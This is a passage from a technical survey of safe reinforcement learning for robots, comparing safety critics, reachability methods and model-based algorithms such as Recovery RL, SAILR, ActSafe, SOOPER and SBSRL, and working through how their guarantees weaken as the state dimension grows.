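Rejecting an action doesn't help if every action the policy would propose is dangerous. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains one policy to do the task and another to reduce the critic's estimate of danger. The recovery policy takes over whenever the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. Even then, the task policy learns from the action it proposed, paired with what happened next, so it learns that dangerous proposals lead to a recovery. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

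The critic estimates a discounted probability, which can understate distant danger. In a task where a robot arm must extract a block without toppling others, one version used a discount factor of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35. A collision that is certain to happen in seven steps then has a value of 0.85⁷, or about 0.32, which is below the threshold, so the action is allowed.

Thananjeyan and colleagues say the mechanism protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the critic's estimate, but they give no formal guarantee. During training, Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on a real surgical robot. The robot had to guide its tip past obstacles to a target using only camera images.

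They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. If it was, the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the recovery policy, a network and a planner that uses a learned model.

| Task | Transitions supplied before training | Of these, with a violation | Later violations with recovery already active |
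|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Block extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In most violations in the first two tasks, the critic detected the danger but the recovery failed. On the real robot, every violation followed an action that the critic had rated as safe.

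### Comparing an action with a backup

A fixed threshold on danger causes trouble in a state where every action is risky, because it blocks all of them. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, instead compare each action with a backup policy, such as braking. Their algorithm, SAILR, intervenes if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η,

where Q now estimates the probability of failing if the agent takes the action and then follows the backup. Suppose η is 0.02. If the backup has a 30% chance of failing and the proposed action 28%, SAILR allows the action, although a threshold of 10% would block it. If the backup's risk is 1% and the action's is 5%, SAILR intervenes and the threshold does not.

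After an intervention, the backup controls the machine, but the learning algorithm treats the episode as finished and receives a reward of −1, so any standard algorithm can train the policy. The backup must be safe from the starting state, but not necessarily from every other state.

SAILR's safety theorem states its assumption about the critic explicitly. Let σ be the largest amount, over all safe states and actions, by which an estimate falls below the discounted estimate one step later, where a failure counts as 1. The discounted probability of failure during training is then at most

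Q(start, backup) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ).

Each step can add a risk of σ + η, and with discounting the total added risk is at most about (σ + η)/(1 − γ). If a learned critic differs from an ideal one by at most e everywhere, σ is at most (1 + γ)e. With γ = 0.99, η = 0 and e = 0.01, the bound on the added risk is 1.99, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the bound to keep the added risk below 1% with the same γ and η, the critic's error must be below about 0.00005 at every safe state and action, including those missing from its training data.

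Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot and a simulated cheetah. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO, Lagrangian training, or Lagrangian training with a conservative critic. But only one of the three point-robot versions used a learned critic. The other two used a model to simulate the backup policy, and the cheetah versions used a hand-written rule or a planner. The low violation counts are therefore better evidence for the intervention rule than for learned predictions.

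SAILR is also meant to produce a policy that stays safe after engineers remove the backup, and the theory covers this if the policy is close to optimal in the modified task. With the hand-written rule, the cheetah agent committed no violations in training, but the policy it learned was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule blocked every action in some states, so the agent had no allowed action to learn there.

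### Learned reachability

More recent work often defines danger using reachability analysis, which determines whether a system can avoid failure forever. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) train a network to estimate φ(s), the probability that the current policy ever breaks a constraint from state s. φ(s) is 1 if s is already unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of φ over the possible next states. Ganai and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the policies before convergence are safe.

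For each state, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead calculates the smallest safety margin that the safest possible policy would encounter in the future. The states where this margin is positive form the set Ω that a perfect filter needs. Exact calculation is limited to about six dimensions, but *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes how deep reinforcement learning can approximate the margin from experience, without equations of motion. It calls this approach very effective for high-dimensional systems.

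Other recent papers describe problems with the approximation. Training updates the estimate at each state from the estimate at the next state. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, warns that errors can spread this way and make learning unstable. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that the edge of the safe set gets harder to locate accurately as systems become more complex. *FAITH* (2026) uses a second network to approximate the nearest safe action, because calculating it directly takes a lot of computation when an action has many components. The filter's properties then hold only "up to learning errors", and either network can be wrong.

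### Errors where data are scarce

All these predictors have to be most accurate where they have the least data. A good filter makes that data even scarcer because it prevents the failures the critic would learn from. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, only one transition in 500,000 shows a failure. A network that always predicted no immediate danger would be right about the other 499,999.

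Average accuracy is a poor test of how well a predictor protects an agent. Dalal and colleagues found that when they trained their network on random episodes that each repeated a single action, it predicted costs more accurately but protected the agent less well. The data were less varied, and the network's accuracy didn't extend to the actions the agent later proposed.

The agent also searches for high reward among the actions that pass the check, which favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates. Suppose 100 actions each have a true risk of 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each action has about a 2.3% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. If that action earns a high reward, training makes the policy choose it more often until a failure corrects the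 critic. This is a statistical argument, not a measurement, and the effect may be smaller in a real network because its errors on similar actions are correlated. Bharadhwaj's training works against this effect by raising the critic's risk estimates for the actions that the policy currently prefers.

In a Gaussian process (GP), the standard deviation grows with distance from the measurements. Far from all of them, if the predicted margin is near 0, the standard deviation is 1 and the multiplier is 2, the lower bound is about −2, so the agent stays away. A critic could output 0.01 or 0.9 at the same place, and its ordinary training doesn't make it predict more danger as the distance from the data grows. A wrong kernel or norm can still make the GP's interval too narrow.

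Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, also try to make a network err on the side of caution. Their network covers many arrangements of obstacles, and they point out that such a network can err in either direction, so it may label unsafe states as safe in a rare arrangement. During training, they search for counterexamples and enlarge the claimed safe set only under an inequality constraint designed to keep it inside the true safe set. Their method had markedly lower collision rates than other learned methods on a quadrotor with ten state variables, but training on counterexamples doesn't prove that none remain. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) also distinguishes training from certifying, and uses formal verification on the trained network.

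### Supplying the failures in advance

Defenders of learned critics reply that the agent doesn't have to cause the failures itself. Engineers can collect them under supervision, take them from logs of other tasks, or generate them in a simulator. Recovery RL supports this with results from a block task, where the agent did much worse without the earlier data but still did well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000. Turning off later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less harm than leaving out the initial training.

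Learned predictors work best when failures do little damage and resemble one another. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected the surgical robot's failures by steering its arm into the nearest obstacle, but nobody would drive a rover into a crater to collect data. A simulator could provide those failures if its designers know that such craters exist. Cameras make the problem harder because the critic must also recognise hazards in images unlike those it trained on. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes image-based filters that learn from observations labelled as failures and then estimate future danger inside a learned model, which may be wrong. The surgical robot's critic, which also worked from images, missed dangers despite its 649 examples.

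## Safe exploration with neural world models

A safety critic predicts danger directly, whereas a world model predicts which state follows a given state and action. An agent can therefore use a world model to simulate a whole episode before acting. If the model also estimates its own uncertainty, the agent can simulate the worst plausible version of the episode and reject any policy that exceeds the safety limit in that simulation.

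Researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, have used this idea to try to combine the provable and neural methods. They prove that an algorithm is safe when its world model is a GP, then run nearly the same algorithm with an ensemble of neural networks. The networks' average prediction replaces the GP's mean μ, and the standard deviation of their predictions replaces σ. An ensemble can learn from far more data than a GP, but the proof assumes a GP.

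### ActSafe and its warm-up period

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) certifies whole policies instead of single states. It assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise, and that each component of this function has an RKHS norm of at most B. A GP's confidence intervals then give a set of plausible models. The agent starts with policies known to meet the cost limit. It adds a new policy if the worst-case cost of a certified policy, plus an allowance for how much the two policies differ, stays within the limit.

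At first the agent ignores reward and runs the certified policy whose predicted path passes through the most uncertain states. This improves the model, so more policies can be certified. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward among the certified policies. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the policy in every episode meets the limit on expected cost and that the agent ends up close to the best policy it could certify. The required number of episodes includes a factor of T⁶, where T is the length of an episode. For episodes of 1,000 steps, this factor alone is 10¹⁸, so the bound shows that learning ends but does not give a useful estimate of when.

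Finding the worst plausible model exactly is too hard, so even the GP experiments approximate it by taking the worst of several simulated trajectories. With this approximation, ActSafe explored a pendulum and a pole on a cart for ten episodes each without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with only the mean prediction was unsafe.

For robots that see through a camera, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural world models. They added a penalty to each step's cost in proportion to how much the networks disagreed, and tuned the penalty's scale. They also gave the agent 200,000 steps to collect data with no safety requirement, because a network with random weights contains no information about danger. After this warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than CPO and two other methods on Safety Gym tasks, though one of those methods earned slightly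 more reward. In a separate test with sparse rewards, ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

According to As and colleagues, the warm-up was under 5% of all the data and could take place under supervision. That is reasonable for a small robot in a laboratory. But the warm-up's 200,000 steps are 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and a rover could be lost in the first episode.

### SOOPER's running budget

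SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a single cautious policy, called the prior policy. This policy must meet the cost limit under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. It can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it may perform poorly at the task.

During an episode, the agent keeps a running total c of the cost so far. Before each action a, it computes Q(s, a), a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if it takes a now and the prior policy does everything afterwards. Leaving out discounting, it takes the action only if

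c + Q(s, a) < d.

The prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode if the amount the agent has used so far plus Q exceeds d. Suppose d is 25. If the agent has used 10 and Q is 12, the total is 22 and the action goes ahead. If it has later used 14 and Q is 13, the total is 27, so the prior policy takes over before the agent tries the action.

To make Q pessimistic without searching for the worst model, SOOPER simulates the mean model and adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step. The proof requires

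λ = C γ(1 + √n) β / ((1 − γ)σ_w),

where n is the number of state dimensions, σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise in the motion, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the bound on the kernel. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 5 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is 14,850. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds about 15 to the cost of a single step, more than half of a budget of 25. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues varied λ as a setting. Larger values made the agent meet the limit more reliably, and smaller ones earned more reward.

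The safety proof compares each switch with the step before it. The previous action passed the test, so the prior policy could finish the episode within the limit on average, whichever plausible model was true. This argument seems to have a gap when the motion is random. Suppose the limit is 25, the model is exact, and an action leads with equal probability to state G or state B. The prior policy would incur no further cost from G and 40 from B. The average is 20, so the action passes. In B, the prior policy takes over and the episode costs 40. In G, the agent has not incurred any cost yet, so it may take an action that costs 24. The expected cost is then (40 + 24)/2 = 32, which is above the limit.

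In G, the agent uses the allowance that was supposed to balance the bad luck in B. This can happen only with noise, and the expected excess is at most the average amount by which the prior policy's forecast exceeds the limit at the switch. The excess may be small for a machine whose motion is nearly predictable, but a designer who relies on the theorem should leave a margin for it.

### Training inside the model

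The agent learns its task policy in simulated episodes within the world model. If a simulated action fails the budget test, the episode ends, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from that point. If that estimate is 40, the agent gains by avoiding the switch to the prior policy only when it can safely earn more than 40. SAILR also ends an episode when its backup takes over, but the designer has to choose the final reward.

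The simulation turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so standard deep reinforcement learning can solve it. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under further smoothness conditions, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. ActSafe's theorem does not bound the reward the agent loses during its exploration phase.

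The agent relied on the prior policy less and less when training included the early endings. Without them, it kept incurring high costs in a cart-pole task and a simulated race-car task, because nothing in training discouraged it from triggering the switch.

The prior policy also helps the agent learn. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. Agents that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal learned faster with that policy as its fallback than with braking as its fallback.

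### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued training under the correct dynamics. The five tasks included a cart-pole, a walking humanoid and a race car. For example, the cart-pole simulator varied the length of the pole, and the race-car simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. They ran each method with five random seeds and estimated a policy's cost by averaging over 128 trajectories. SOOPER's highest average cost during training stayed within the limit on all five tasks. Its reward on each task roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit.

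It also stayed safe under random disturbances to the actions, which were as large as 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The prior policies had trained without these disturbances. The result is useful evidence because such disturbances break the proof's assumption of additive Gaussian noise.

In a version of the cart-pole task, the agent saw only three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. An image network trained under altered dynamics compressed them into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER's world model learned to predict those numbers. The agent met the constraint throughout learning and came close to the best possible reward.

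The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and motion-capture cameras made the car harder to control. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs with different seeds, SOOPER learned to earn about twice the prior policy's reward, and the measured costs stayed within the limit. A second test, also with five runs, used a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car, and the agent again improved without exceeding the limit.

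### SBSRL's sampled models

SOOPER represents all the plausible models with one model and a penalty. SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, instead draws M complete models at random from the GP and requires a policy to be safe in every one. If one sampled model is close enough to the real motion, a policy that is safe in all the samples is also safe in reality, even if nobody knows which sample is the close one.

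The algorithm works as follows.

1. It draws M functions from the GP before learning starts. Each one describes a possible way for the machine to move.
2. After each episode, it updates the GP and clips every sampled function to the new confidence interval. If the interval is valid, clipping can only move a sample closer to the truth.
3. It looks for the policy with the most reward under the mean model whose expected cost is at most d − Δ in every sampled model. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference between the closest sample and reality.
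4. It also requires the predicted path to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, exploration is finished.

The last rule replaces an exploration bonus. If the highest-reward policy is already informative enough, the rule has no effect, and the agent doesn't give up any reward to explore. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs meets the limit on expected cost.

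Vignola and colleagues tested the GP version with 30 samples and five random seeds. A pendulum had to swing up without turning too fast, and a cart had to swing up a pole without moving too far from the centre. SBSRL met the constraint in every episode of both tasks. When the constraint applied only to the mean model, the agent violated it in both tasks, so accounting for the model's uncertainty matters even in systems this small.

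However, the main GP experiments didn't use the proof's sampling method, which keeps M functions fixed. For speed and a fair comparison with ActSafe, they used a new random error at every simulated step. In a separate comparison, the fixed functions also produced no violations. A third version, which drew new functions from the updated GP after every episode, had small violations in the cart-pole task.

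The hardware experiment used the same kind of race car, with an ensemble of five networks. The car has seven state variables and two controls. To compensate for delays, the agent's input combined five consecutive sets of these nine values, for a total of 45 dimensions. The networks first learned from 25,000 real transitions collected by a safe but mediocre policy. Vignola and colleagues then trained the agent on the car for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The agent earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that constrained only the average prediction had higher costs during training.

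They also ran the ensemble version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They trained five starting models from the same recorded data and did five training runs from each. SBSRL stayed within the limit in all 25 runs on each task.

### How many samples the proof needs

The proof requires enough samples to make it likely that at least one is close to the real motion. Let ζ be the largest difference allowed between that sample and reality. With d now standing for the number of state dimensions, the required number is

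M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))).

Here e^(−φ) is the probability that a random function from the GP, with its mean subtracted, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The term B²/2 accounts for the true function differing from the GP's mean. Each state dimension has its own function, and all d functions must be close at once, so their probabilities multiply and d appears in the exponent. Take B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05.

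| State dimensions | Samples required |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 440 |
| 4 | about 66,000 |
| 7 | about 120 million |
| 10 | about 2 × 10¹¹ |

The GP experiments used 30 samples and the neural ones used 5. With 30 samples in two dimensions, the formula guarantees only an 18% chance that one sample is close enough. The race car has seven state variables, even without counting the history in its input.

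Assuming a φ of 2 is also optimistic, because it means about one random function in seven stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The margin Δ equals ζ√d T²/σ_w if each step costs at most 1, and it must be smaller than the safety margin of the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy has a margin of 5, an episode lasts 100 steps, the noise σ_w is 0.1 and d is 4. Then ζ must be below 0.000025. If the GP has a prior standard deviation of 1, a random function is within ζ of zero at any single point with probability about 0.00002, so φ is at least 10.8. Four dimensions then require more than 10²⁰ samples.

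The bound comes from Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. Their upper limits on φ for common kernels grow as ζ shrinks and as the model takes more inputs, which include both state and actions. In return, they can rely on a bound on the RKHS norm instead of assuming that the real motion is a random draw from the GP. The norm estimate of Tokmak and colleagues makes that assumption about the safety function.

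Vignola and colleagues call the number a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. A plausible reason is that safety requires only that at least one sampled model predict a cost as high as the real one for the policy the agent chooses, not that it match reality everywhere. If each of five models independently had an even chance of doing so, at least one would in 97% of cases. But networks trained on the same data can share errors, and the agent searches for policies for which all five models predict a low cost. The 97% is therefore optimistic, and the theorem doesn't give a better estimate.

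Another problem is that adding networks trained on the same data to the ensemble may only repeat the same mistake, whereas drawing more functions from a GP eventually produces one near the truth. Vignola and colleagues say that their neural version "does not inherit the GP theorems". Larger ensembles did make the agent more cautious in a cart-pole test, keeping it further below the cost limit with a slight loss of reward.

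### Does disagreement reveal error?

SOOPER's proof requires a well-calibrated model, but not a close sample. For a GP, calibration follows from the bound on the norm. Wendl and colleagues report that their ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice, but the wider evidence is mixed.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) compares several kinds of classifier on artificial data and finds that Bayesian and ensemble methods, except random forests, estimate their own lack of knowledge well. But the neural ensemble was most uncertain in slightly different regions from those where its members were most likely to be miscalibrated. An earlier experimental study, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), finds that uncertainty estimates from deep ensembles and two other methods depart from what theory predicts, and questions how useful those estimates are.

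Results from classifiers are only indirect evidence about models of a robot's motion. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests neural dynamics models of a robot with 45 dimensions, including ensembles of five. The models' uncertainty estimates were better at ranking predictions by reliability than at giving the size of the error. A ranking is enough to direct exploration toward the most uncertain predictions, but a safety limit also depends on the size of the error. If the true error is three times the reported standard deviation, an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction will not contain the true value.

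In the same paper, the one-step-ahead ranking held in 23 of the 45 dimensions when tested on four independent trajectories, which looked no better than chance. The paper attributes this to the small number of trajectories, not to the model.

A designer can correct a wrong scale by multiplying every standard deviation by a constant, provided the error is similar everywhere. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that good calibration on average does not guarantee it in rare, safety-critical cases. For example, a car might be next to an obstacle on 1% of its steps. If the model's intervals never contained the truth on those steps but did on 97% of the others, they would still contain it on 96% of all steps. The survey recommends comparing a model's uncertainty just before a violation with its uncertainty in states that are unfamiliar but harmless.

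World models that work from images add another source of error. Their networks predict a compressed description of the scene, and researchers usually take agreement among the networks as a sign that the model matches reality. *Biased Dreams* (2026) examines the limits of this inference. If the compression leaves out an obstacle, for example, all the networks can agree on a prediction that omits it. ActSafe's camera experiments and SOOPER's image-based cart-pole both measure disagreement in this kind of compressed space.

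### Averages and clean runs

The theorems for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL limit only expected cost, and the experiments mostly report averages too. In SOOPER's simulations, one trajectory with a cost of 1,000 and 127 trajectories with a cost of 15 each would average 22.7 and stay within a limit of 25.

The cost in the race-car tests is the kinetic energy that the car loses when it hits a tyre. Vignola and colleagues set the limit at 15 so that the car could touch the tyres lightly. That is sensible for a model car, but a result with no constraint violations can still include collisions.

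Even if all five of SOOPER's runs on the car were free of violations, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 45% per run, because a method that failed in 45% of its runs would still produce five clean ones about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For SBSRL's three runs, the figure is 63%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take 299 clean runs. Both papers also plot the average cost over their hardware runs with its standard error, which can hide a violation in a single run.

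SBSRL's 25 simulated runs per task would bring the figure down to 11% if they were independent. But they came from only five starting models, so if failures depend mainly on the starting model, 25 runs give little more evidence than five. Successive episodes within a run share almost all their data and much of the same policy, so counting three runs of 75 episodes as 225 separate tests would overstate the evidence.

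### Where the first safe policy comes from

Each of these methods moves some of the danger to an earlier stage. ActSafe collects its first data without a safety requirement. SOOPER needs a policy that is already safe, and SBSRL needs a starting model accurate enough to certify a policy as safe. In SBSRL's simulated tasks, the recorded data came from a policy that may have been unsafe.

SOOPER can at least start from a very cautious policy. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues trained three prior policies for different gaps between simulator and reality, with more caution for larger gaps. Starting from each one, the agent met the constraint and reached the best performance. The requirement is therefore easier to meet, because a designer who is unsure of the simulator can choose a worse but safer policy. The designer still has to know roughly how wrong the simulator could be. If the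 gap is larger than expected, the prior policy may be unsafe, and the agent would switch to it when the budget is nearly used up.

SOOPER and SBSRL also rely on resets between episodes. A person can easily reset a model car by lifting it away from the tyres, but can't lift a rover out of a crater on Mars. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. leave both reset-free learning and constraints on individual states to future work.

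## Which assumptions fail first as the state space grows

Most of the proofs come from problems with a few dimensions, and their assumptions fail in four different ways as the number of dimensions grows. A rover's position on a map takes two numbers to describe. The networks for Vignola and colleagues' race car received 45 numbers at every step, and those for the simulated humanoid in CRAX received 376.

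An assumption can become false, for example if the rover meets a cliff steeper than the assumed Lipschitz constant allows. It can be true but impossible to know, as when the designer has no way to find the correct constant. It can take too long to check. Or it can hold but give a guarantee too weak to be useful, such as that exploration will end after a trillion measurements.

Only two of these four failures directly put the machine at risk. If an assumption is false, the agent may crash even though it passed every check. If nobody can know whether an assumption is true, the designer has to guess, and a guess that is too optimistic is just as dangerous. The other two failures leave the agent safe but limit what it can do. A check that takes too long certifies nothing, so the agent stays where it started, and the machine is at risk only if an engineer skips the check. With a useless guarantee,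 the agent may be unable to learn.

### Checking a whole region

To certify a region of attraction, Berkenkamp and colleagues test the points of a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. They measure distance with the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. Suppose there are q state variables, each between −1 and 1, and a grid point sits at the centre of each cubic cell. If the cell has half-width h, its corners are qh from the centre, so h can be at most τ/q. Each axis then needs q/τ cells, and the whole grid needs (q/τ)^q.

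With τ = 0.01, this comes to 4 × 10⁴ cells in two dimensions, 2.6 × 10¹⁰ in four and 10³⁰ in ten. A computer that tests a billion cells per second takes 26 seconds in four dimensions, about nine hours in five, a year and a half in six and about 3 × 10¹³ years in ten. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this "curse of dimensionality" and point out that the agent doesn't have to update its policy in real time. A nine-hour check is therefore acceptable, but a check in ten dimensions would still take far too long.

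A better arrangement of points would not help enough. The states within τ of one point fill a volume of (2τ)^q/q!, so any arrangement needs at least q!/τ^q points, which is still 3.6 × 10²⁶ in ten dimensions. A coarser grid doesn't help either, because a grid of a billion cells in ten dimensions has a τ of about 1.26. In the earlier example, L was 4 and the Lyapunov value at the tested state was 0.50. With that grid, the value would have to fall by more than 5 in one step, which is impossible because it can't go below zero.

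The theorem about exploration also depends on the grid, because it requires more measurements than the number of state-action pairs that an ideal explorer could certify. If that explorer could certify 1% of the ten-dimensional grid, with one action per state, the theorem would require more than 10²⁸ measurements.

### The safe seed

Suppose engineers certify a cube with sides of length 0.2 around the resting state, in a space where each variable ranges from 0 to 1. This seed fills 4% of the space in two dimensions, 0.16% in four and 0.00001% in ten. To start with 4% of the space, they would have to certify 72% of each variable's range in ten dimensions and 93% in 45, which would mean doing most of the agent's exploration for it.

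The seed assumption can still hold as dimensions are added. A single state where the machine can safely stay put is enough for SafeMDP in any number of dimensions, though the agent has more space left to explore. A Lyapunov certificate needs a larger seed when the grid is coarse, because the test cannot pass where v is smaller than the margin Lτ and the seed has to cover all of those states. With L = 4, the seed must include every state with v below 0.04 if τ is 0.01, and every state with v below about 5 if τ is 1.26.

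A seed that is a policy, as in SOOPER and SBSRL, avoids this problem because a policy does not occupy a share of the state space. The designer only has to show that the policy meets the cost limit from the states where episodes begin.

### How much there is to learn

As the number of dimensions, q, grows, each measurement also provides less information about the rest of the space. The mean squared distance between two random points in a q-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is q/6. For a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.5, the kernel value at that distance is 0.51 in two dimensions, 0.26 in four, 0.04 in ten and 0.0000003 in 45. A measurement at one random point in 45 dimensions therefore provides practically no information about another. Increasing the length scale with the square root of q would keep the kernel value constant, but it would require assuming a much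 smoother function.

The information gain γ measures this difficulty more precisely. Its growth depends on d, the number of inputs to the Gaussian process (GP), which includes the actions if the GP models a machine's motion. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, determined the growth rates for two common kernels. For n measurements, and leaving out constants, they are

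- n^(d/(2ν+d)) for the Matérn kernel, where ν is roughly the number of times the modelled functions can be differentiated;
- (log n)^(d+1) / (log log n)^d for the squared exponential kernel.

They proved matching lower bounds, so a better analysis could improve only the constants. Earlier bounds for the Matérn kernel were much worse. With ν = 5/2 and ten inputs, the original exponent was 0.96, so γ could grow almost as fast as the amount of data. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) reduced the exponent to 0.67, apart from logarithmic factors, in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*. According to Janz and colleagues, that approach relied on an unverified property of the kernels, which their own proof does not need.

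For the squared exponential kernel, the number of inputs appears only in the exponents of logarithms. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) concludes that this smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality". That is true when there are enough measurements, but the number needed can be very large. Going from a thousand measurements to a million multiplies the formula by about 4 with two inputs, 94 with ten and 70 million with 45. The actual increase can't be 70 million, because a thousand times as many measurements can provide at most a thousand times as much information. With 45 inputs, the formula therefore applies only to data sets much larger than these.

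### What the optimality theorems demand

The theorems that guarantee a thorough or near-optimal result require γ to grow slowly. For SafeMDP and Berkenkamp's algorithm, the number of measurements must eventually outgrow β²γ, and therefore γ², because β² grows in proportion to γ. With the Matérn rate, this requires 2d/(2ν+d) < 1, or ν > d/2.

SBSRL's theorem requires γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of measurements. The same calculation gives 3d/(2ν+d) < 1, so ν must exceed d. For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over N episodes grows at most as γ^(7/2) √N, apart from a logarithmic factor inside γ. This bound must grow more slowly than N to show that the agent approaches the best safe policy. That requires 7d/(2ν+d) < 1, so ν must exceed 3d.

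| | 2 dimensions | 4 | 10 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells, τ = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁶⁴ |
| Share of the space in the seed | 4% | 0.16% | 0.00001% | 3.5 × 10⁻³⁰% |
| Kernel value between two random points | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Growth of γ from 1,000 to a million measurements, Matérn with ν = 5/2 | 7 times | 22 times | 100 times | 500 times |
| ν needed for SafeMDP and Berkenkamp's algorithm | above 1 | above 2 | above 5 | above 22.5 |
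| ν needed for SBSRL | above 2 | above 4 | above 10 | above 45 |
| ν needed for SOOPER | above 6 | above 12 | above 30 | above 135 |

All the entries are derivations, not measurements. In the last five rows, the dimensions are the inputs to the GP.

With the common choice of ν = 5/2, SafeMDP's condition holds for up to four inputs and SBSRL's for up to two, but SOOPER's fails even for one. The race car has nine inputs even without the stacked history, so SBSRL's condition would require ν above 9 and SOOPER's above 27.

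The designer can satisfy all these conditions by choosing the squared exponential kernel, the limit of the Matérn kernel as ν grows. But that kernel rules out kinks, and a machine's motion can change abruptly when a foot touches the ground or a wheel hits a tyre. The guarantee of learning therefore depends on an assumption that is more likely to be false.

The safety theorems for SBSRL and SOOPER don't require γ to grow slowly, because a larger γ only widens the confidence intervals and makes the agent more cautious. If the kernel isn't smooth enough, the agent is therefore still guaranteed to stay safe but may not learn well. SBSRL's safety proof has a separate problem, since the number of sampled models it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

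### The order of failure

The norm bound fails first, because designers cannot reliably supply it even for a function of one variable. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, a misjudged bound caused trouble in one dimension. More dimensions make the norm harder to estimate.

The guarantee of near-optimal learning fails next, somewhere between one and five inputs if ν is 5/2. This derivation shows where the proofs stop applying. It doesn't show that the algorithms learn badly, and both SBSRL and SOOPER improved their policies on the real car.

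The next assumption to fail is that a whole region can be checked. The derivation puts the limit at five or six dimensions, which is broadly consistent with experience. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) say in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* that SafeOpt is difficult to apply above three dimensions because it relies on a grid. Oh and colleagues put the limit of dynamic programming at six dimensions, and the largest formally checked certificate in the SCORE comparison had ten. The exact limit depends on the tolerance and the computer, but a computer a thousand times as fast would add only about one dimension to the grid.

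Checking the whole state space is the first condition for safety to fail as the number of dimensions grows. The more scalable methods don't attempt it. SOOPER and PS2-RL keep a safety proof but check only what would happen from the current state.

Neural ensembles are harder to place in this order. Their uncertainty estimates were unreliable on a 45-dimensional robot, but without the same test on a lower-dimensional one, it isn't clear whether dimension was the cause.

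Irreversibility doesn't belong in this order because it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The rover's crater is a trap in two dimensions, while a robot arm with many joints may be able to undo every movement it makes in free space. The search for a way back does depend on dimension if the algorithm has to examine every state. The abrupt changes in motion that come with contact don't result from higher dimension either. A legged robot has more of them than a pendulum and also has more state variables, but the extra variables don't cause the abrupt changes.

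### Searching along a line

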